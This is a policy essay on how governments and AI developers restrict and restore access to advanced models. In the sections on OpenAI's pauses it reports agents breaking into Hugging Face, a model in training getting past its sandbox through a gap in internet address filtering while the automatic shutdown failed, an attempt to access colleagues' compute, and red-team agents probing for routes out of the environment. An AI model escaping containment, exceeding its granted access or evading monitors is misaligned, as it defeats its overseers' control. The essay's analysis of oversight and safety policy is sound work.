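The developers still need a good rule for combining the scores. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the router jailbreak rises from 5 points to 9. A universal jailbreak that only a foreign intelligence agency knew about and could use would score high on the first two criteria and low on the others. Its total would be 8, so simple addition would rank it below an attack on one brand of router. The criteria also do not directly measure damage, although Anthropic gives attacks on power grids and banks as examples of the most severe class. For those cases, it promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

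On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain and probably for breadth. The public descriptions are not detailed enough to score it on the other two criteria. A government might hesitate to rely on scores from developers, who lose money when they have to withdraw a model. But officials could do their own scoring on the same scale, and any disagreement would then be about a particular criterion.

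### Is remote access an export?

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text back. The model's weights stay where they are. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a license for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

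Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary users. Officials could also try to control certain answers from the model, since the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and he did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

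The government's case is weakest on the remaining issue, access to the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites the Bureau's 2016 statement that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

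The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers have copied abilities from its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay reasonably compares distillation to working back from object code, though distillation may be a more practical threat. But distillation gives a rival an imitation of the model's behavior, not its weights, and most users never try it.

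In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau authority over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this authority today. The bill is good evidence of that but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end doubts about whether it exists.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked the exemption for published software that has circulated widely. That argument is in tension with the claim that users receive no software. If people could use Fable 5 only on Anthropic's computers, it is hard to see how Anthropic had published the program.

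Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, claiming that the loss of Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud and that the order violated legal protections for informational materials.

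*Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears not to have been decided, settled or dismissed. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the case might end as moot, as Philip Karn's lawsuit over encryption code did. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Until a court rules or Congress acts, the Commerce Department can make the same claim about another developer's model.

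### GPT-5.6 Sol: a limit without an order

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, it limited access to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. O'Brien describes the partners as customers the administration had approved, which suggests that officials had a larger role.

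OpenAI had its own evidence that Sol was safe enough to release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The company concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

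CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process. He described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The public release began on July 9, thirteen days after the preview.

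The public waited about as long for Sol as for Fable 5's return, but Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using, while OpenAI had time to prepare and its customers lost no existing access. However, a company that objects to an export control can sue. OpenAI had formally agreed to the limit, though it had good reason not to refuse two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, and a customer left off the list would have had no order to challenge.

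OpenAI complied but objected to the process, writing that this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

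The strongest reason for officials to help choose the first users is that they may know things a company doesn't, such as which networks a foreign government is attacking. A short list also limits the damage if testers discover a serious weakness. But early access to a better model is commercially valuable, and officials could use it to reward friendly companies. OpenAI did not name its approved customers, so competitors could not tell why officials had left them out. Altman was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI at the time, which would have given the government a financial interest in the models it was reviewing.

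## AI developers' own limits: staged release, trusted access and resumed work

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol because the government asked it to. AI developers have also held back models and stopped training on their own initiative, then decided themselves when to continue. The company that sets such a restriction also gathers the evidence for lifting it and judges whether the evidence is good enough. Outsiders can judge the decision much better if the company published its condition for lifting the restriction in advance and lets someone else examine the evidence.

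### GPT-2 in four stages, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly fluent text. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Three larger versions followed. The table gives their sizes in parameters, or weights.

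| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own judgment that the full model was too risky to release |
| May | 355 million | How easily people could produce coherent text with each size, and how soon others might build similar models |
| August | 774 million | Outside research, including a survey in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
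| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and a credibility score only slightly above the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72) |

Each release provided some evidence about the risk of the next. If few people misused the 774-million-parameter version and the full model was only slightly more convincing, the full model would probably add little danger. The August survey was less reassuring, since it showed that generated text could already fool many readers.

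OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but said this was too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 written by people.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the threat. GPT-2 was a larger version of a known design, and withholding it brought the company a lot of publicity while preventing academics from checking its claims. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. That supports the critics, although careful propagandists might have gone undetected.

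OpenAI had promised a discussion by a certain date, but had not said what findings would lead it to release the full model. But outsiders could check much of the evidence, because anyone could download and test the smaller versions, and research partners studied the larger ones before their release. Outsiders cannot check evidence this way when a company offers a model only through an online service.

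### Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including plainly harmless ones. On August 7, 59 days after the launch, the company narrowed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

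Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model (now Claude Opus 5), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic keeps this restriction because useful and harmful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the microbe that causes the disease. In its assessments, the company found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere.

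To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for how many get through. The 85% reduction in switches doesn't measure this, because a filter that blocked nothing would have reduced them by 100%.

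In June, Anthropic had left out the opposite figure, how many more harmless requests its new cybersecurity classifier would block. Readers need both figures to judge either change, because a developer can nearly always improve one by letting the other get worse.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with a broad filter. It wanted people in other fields to have the model immediately, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone by weeks or months. But its announcement cites no error rate, set in advance, that the new classifier had to meet. Although any user can notice fewer interruptions, testing whether the classifier lets dangerous answers through takes experts who can recognize them. Even if publishing those experts' questions would be unwise, Anthropic could publish the share that got past the classifier.

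Anthropic has since begun giving verified life sciences professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Trusted access to Astra's cyber capabilities

Trusted access means giving a capability to vetted users while withholding it from the public. In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing such a program for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In a plan published in April 2026, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and limiting strong cyber capabilities to a few selected organizations. It reasoned that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models, and that many of the systems they attack are old or poorly patched, too many for a few well-equipped security firms to repair.

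For GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber tools, OpenAI chose something close to the narrow access it had opposed in April. On August 7 it determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which it had concluded GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach. On September 1 it confirmed the rating and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organizations and then more widely. It also planned to widen access to the strongest tools through a program called Daybreak.

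The clearest expansion of access since then has been to the ordinary version. On December 2 OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to keep OpenAI's models, including Astra, available in the coding tool Grok Build, formerly Cursor. OpenAI had planned in August to end the arrangement because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. According to The Standard, the new agreement includes stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs. More programmers can now use Astra, but The Standard's report does not mention the restricted cyber capabilities, so it does not show that more of them can use Astra to attack software.

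Press accounts describe the people who get the stronger tools only in general terms, as testers or "qualifying users," and do not explain what checks applicants must pass or what evidence would lead OpenAI to admit more people. Verifying identity would keep out an anonymous criminal but not a spy with a real job at a security company. Asking applicants to prove that they are authorized to test a particular system would address that problem better, though it would be slow for a researcher examining widely used open-source code. Unless OpenAI explains its choices, rejected applicants cannot tell whether they failed a security check or were simply not invited.

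### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

Before September 2026, OpenAI had already resumed work after self-imposed pauses. In July it described how it restored internal access to a model that had taken actions it should not have. Staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, though an outside reviewer might have rated one of them, a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources, more seriously.

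In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI ran smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment," or evidence that the models would behave as intended. The company did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

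It did publish a precise rule for emergencies. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

An incident soon tested the rule. On September 20, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and sent queries through it to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected an automatic shutdown that did not happen, which caused confusion. The chatbot did not identify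 the person, so the incident did little harm, but it showed that a published rule may not work in practice.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, a condition only OpenAI could judge, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and described the paper as a set of initial guidelines. It resumed training on October 1.

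During the pause, OpenAI installed two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September 20 access. It also tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Models in training already worked in an "offline world" of stored web pages, where they could practice browsing without reaching live sites. The computers still have some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run the system.

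OpenAI tested the defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. Its researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made the test harder on the defenses than a blind search. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that kept a limited connection. OpenAI fixed flaws and reported them to the software's makers, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no very easy way to get online without the monitors noticing.

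That is a weaker claim than saying no escape route exists. It allows for a difficult escape, or an easy one that the monitors would catch, so much depends on the monitors and on how quickly staff respond. The tests are good evidence about attacks that OpenAI's current models could carry out, but they cannot rule out an attack by a stronger model, and OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find other gaps.

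Twenty-two days after the restart, on October 23, OpenAI published its account of these tests, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Each had sent one researcher to examine the company's code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Their review ran from July 21 to August 11, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so it could not show whether the October restart was safe. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive details.

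OpenAI is keeping its restriction on internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access." Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would look like.

### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models and delay the start of training for its next model from November to January. The training delay gives the company at least six more weeks to improve its security and safety work. Scripps News reports that Amodei called this delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, he attributed the release pause to safeguards that were not strong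 enough to prevent possible misuse.

The training delay has a planned end. Press accounts describe the release pause as a way to let safety measures catch up with the models, but they give no date or test result that would end it. Anthropic could achieve that purpose by making its classifiers more reliable, admitting only vetted users or deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each option would protect the public to a different degree.

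Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects and setting up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. It plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help develop their successors. Outsiders could check this wait more easily than the state of the safeguards if Anthropic let them see when training ended and when that development work began. The company already works with outside evaluators, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether these evaluators will have any part in ending the release pause.

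Commercial pressure makes this question more important. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, and Amodei acknowledged that the delays were costly. A company that accepts such losses is probably worried about more than its image. But the losses also give it a reason to end the pause early, because investors can see lost sales much more easily than a gradual improvement in safety.

### Why the companies decide alone

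Amodei opposes a complete halt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. For now he wants to slow down, and he has proposed legislation requiring outside testing.

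OpenAI says it has not adopted a stricter standard because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is hard to predict, so a safety case for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an airliner. This is a fair objection to fixing every detail in advance, since a list of conditions written before September 20 might well have omitted the filtering gap that the model used. But a company does not need to predict each flaw to publish what kind of test it will run, how long the test will last and what result would prevent a restart.

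Confidentiality is another obstacle. AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to competitors, and a detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker. METR and Redwood worked within these limits by using computers that stayed on OpenAI's premises. This protected the company's secrets, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's choices about what to remove.

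Companies can also act quickly, since they see their own monitoring data and can stop a training run without a new law or regulation. OpenAI paused on the day of the September incident and restarted 11 days later. Speed is a stronger argument for letting a company stop on its own than for letting it restart on its own. An unnecessary pause costs money and delays useful work, but a mistaken restart can harm people who had no part in the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

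## Proposed rules for restricting and re-admitting AI capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves when to resume work because no American law required them to prove anything first. By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a presidential order on testing was in force, lawmakers had competing bills to consider, and the European Commission had gained the power to take a model off the market. These texts contain much more about stopping a model than about releasing it again.

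### Thirty days of voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

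A developer that volunteers gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and helps officials choose those partners. The order sets no interval between that first private release and public release.

The order sets no standard of proof because officials make no decision at the end of the 30 days. It states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and a developer can release its model whatever the testers find. PBS reports that Trump canceled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order, and suggests that a longer testing period might have seemed too burdensome.

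The order creates no restrictions, so it has no rule for ending them. But it left agencies' other legal powers intact, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of them on June 12 to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. The restriction came three days after the model's release, even though Anthropic had let government testers examine it before launch.

The order's test also covers only cyber capabilities. That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests that would cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

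### Anthropic's October draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

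Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would examine these developers regularly and have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk. The published summaries mention no deadline for the department or the judge.

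Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June it lost two models because of a letter, and it says the government gave it the supporting evidence only verbally. A court would normally require more than that and let the company respond.

The word "imminent" is a problem because officials may know that a model can write a dangerous attack without being able to show that anyone is about to use it. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently reported caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the standard, although it showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

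Critics also doubted the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. These concerns matter because Commerce may first learn of a danger from an evaluator that the developer pays. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but Stanciuc reports no promise to change the standard for stopping a model.

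Both critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if officials found that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

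### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

Amodei's proposals of November 30 go well beyond his company's October draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them an "early outline" for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed outside testers would have to test the most advanced models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, even if it was not imminent. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws.

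He also proposes a waiting period to prevent a runaway cycle in which each AI system builds a better one without human involvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The restriction would then end automatically, like the temporary conditions on satellite images, unless a qualified agency extended it.

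This wait may achieve less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

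Amodei would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. This is close to a rule for release, because a developer would know what kind of progress would lift the block. But he gives no specific values and would leave an agency to set them.

Some critics wanted the proposals to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but asks who would judge companies' risk reports and what would happen to a company that treated them as a formality. If regulators used the power to block, that would answer part of his question, but they would still need evidence selected by someone other than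 the company.

### OpenAI's safety cases

The October draft requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous, while OpenAI's September proposal, which concerns training, puts the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case starts from one main claim, such as that a model in training cannot do serious harm online. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest part.

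OpenAI's incident of September 20 shows how a safety case could help. One written for that run might have claimed that filters blocked every route to the internet, that monitors would notice a breach, and that the run would then stop quickly. Only the claim about the monitors proved true. A reviewer who asked for a record of the automatic shutdown working in a test could have found the weakness in the shutdown beforehand. The gap in the filters would have been harder to find, because a safety case covers only the failures its writers think of.

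Requiring a developer to produce this documentation before continuing a run protects the public if officials are slow to act, because the run stays stopped by default. But much depends on who decides whether the developer's argument is good enough. OpenAI made that judgment itself when it restarted training in October. Its proposal also leaves open when the public should get the finished model.

### The European Commission's powers

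The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

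The article allows the Commission to require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern," but allows it to restrict the model whenever that step is "necessary and appropriate." The Commission does not have to show that harm is imminent or go to court first, although the provider can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

Before the Commission acts, its AI Office can open a formal dialogue with a model's provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lutnick also released Fable 5 in exchange for commitments, but he did so without a written procedure.

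The European procedure is designed to avoid a restriction, but Article 93 provides no procedure for ending one. It sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and no test for letting a withdrawn model return. Elsewhere in the Act, however, a provider whose model has been designated as a systemic risk can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months if there are new reasons.

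### If nobody decides

| Proposal | If nobody decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | The developer can release the model | The order imposes none |
| October draft bill | The model stays available | No procedure reported; presumably the judge lifts the order |
| Amodei's waiting period | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days | Automatically, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's power to block | Unclear | When safety has improved enough, by a measure not yet set |
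| OpenAI's safety cases | Training stays stopped | The developer completes an adequate safety case |
| EU AI Act | The model stays on the market | No rule in Article 93 |

Most of these defaults favor the developer until someone imposes a restriction. After that, they tend to favor the restriction, because a judge's order or a Commission decision stays in force until someone changes it. A developer would then have to show that its model was safe enough without knowing what level of safety was required. Anthropic was in this position in June, and it got its models back only because officials were willing to negotiate.

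### Marginal risk

Researchers have suggested two kinds of evidence that could fill this gap. The first is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor describes a specific threat, works out how serious it is without the model and how well existing defenses handle it, then looks for evidence that the model makes it worse. The first criterion in Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks measures much the same thing.

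Woodward and Rogoyski give further results from the British and American tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. On a test of attacks against browser software, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. In a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore looks like an advance over other open models but unremarkable next to closed ones. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary criminals cannot do, so it is fairer to compare Kimi K3 with the tools an attacker can actually get.

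Assessments of marginal risk can also miss gradual change. If each new model scored eight points higher than the last, officials might approve five in a row as small steps, even though together they gave attackers a 40-point gain. Officials who raised the limits on computer exports faced a similar problem, since each release made the next look less important. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would show the total increase.

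For open-weight models, the assessor should ignore the safeguards, because users can remove them. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. He argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, since the researchers did this through OpenAI's service. But a company can screen or close such a service, and withdraw a hosted model if it has underestimated the danger. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An estimate of the danger that is good enough for a hosted model may therefore be too uncertain for an open one.

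Gomes's stronger argument is that a restriction will lead some users to turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or unsupervised copies, where officials see less of what they do. If he is right, an assessor who assumes those users would go without the capability will overstate the harm a restriction prevents.

### Time for defenders to prepare

The other kind of evidence concerns defenders. When one company reaches a new capability, others usually need time to match it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. Defenders can use it to repair software, watch for new attacks or prepare medical supplies. On this view, the case for wider access gets stronger as they finish that work, even if the model has not changed.

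The share of devices still vulnerable is easier to measure than the chance of a disaster, at least for software. Suppose a model can attack a million devices, and their owners patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After 90 days, 125,000 devices are still vulnerable, and it takes about 200 days for the number to fall below 10,000. A fixed wait of 60 or 90 days could be far too short for these devices and needlessly long for a browser that updates itself overnight. A better rule would set the share of devices that must be patched before the model is released.

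Such a rule could also keep a useful model off the market because some owners never update their equipment. New flaws may also appear before defenders have fixed the old ones. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI models may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Officials would need to decide in advance how much unrepaired equipment they could accept. Preparing for a biological attack would take longer and be harder to measure, because software updates can't protect people from disease.

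Open-weight models shorten the time defenders have. Britain and the United States published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, only four days before its Chinese developer planned to release the weights. None of the American proposals could have made the developer wait. Defenders can count on having only until someone in any country publishes a model with the same ability.

A developer should wait to release open weights until most of the repairs are finished, because it will have no way to pause the release if attacks begin. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to be able to shut down their most advanced systems, according to WLRN. A shutdown mechanism would work for a model on the company's own computers, but probably not for copies running elsewhere.

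### One model under two proposals

In this hypothetical example, a company finishes training a model called Heron and plans to offer it to the public 45 days later. Heron is much more capable than its predecessors and can write working attacks on a controller used in many small water plants. Repairs will reach most of the plants by day 75. The table shows what would happen to Heron under Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November outline. The dates of official action are assumptions, since neither proposal is known to set them.

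| Day | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company can use Heron to develop its next model | A 60-day wait prevents this, except for safety work |
| 20 | An evaluator discovers the attacks and considers the risk imminent | A licensed tester discovers the attacks |
| 23 | The evaluator must have told Commerce | The regulator is studying the results |
| 30 | Commerce asks a judge to suspend Heron | The regulator finds the risk unacceptable and blocks the release |
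| 45 | Heron goes on sale because the judge has not ruled | Heron stays off the market |
| 50 | The judge suspends Heron | No change |
| 60 | No change | The wait ends, and the company can use Heron to develop its next model |
| 75 | Most plants are safe, but the order remains | Most plants are safe, but the block remains |

Under the October draft, the public can use Heron for five days while most plants are still vulnerable. A judge might prevent this by issuing a temporary order before day 45. If the judge instead decides that the attacks are possible but not imminent, Heron stays on sale and the plants are exposed for 30 days. Under the November outline, the plants are not exposed if the regulator acts in time. The 60-day wait does not help prevent this exposure, because it does not cover sales to the public.

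If the company publishes Heron's weights on day 45 instead, the judge's order on day 50 can stop it from distributing more copies, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it to attack plants until the repairs are done.

By day 75, the danger that justified the restriction has mostly passed. Under the October draft, the company would probably have to return to court and show that circumstances had changed. Under the November outline, it would have to persuade the regulator, which has no known deadline for answering. A rule based on defenders' preparation would provide an obvious review date in both cases.

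Water plants might also be ready sooner if their security staff could use Heron to look for related flaws while it was unavailable to everyone else. The June 2 order lets officials and developers choose such users together before a wider release, but only if the developer agrees to take part.
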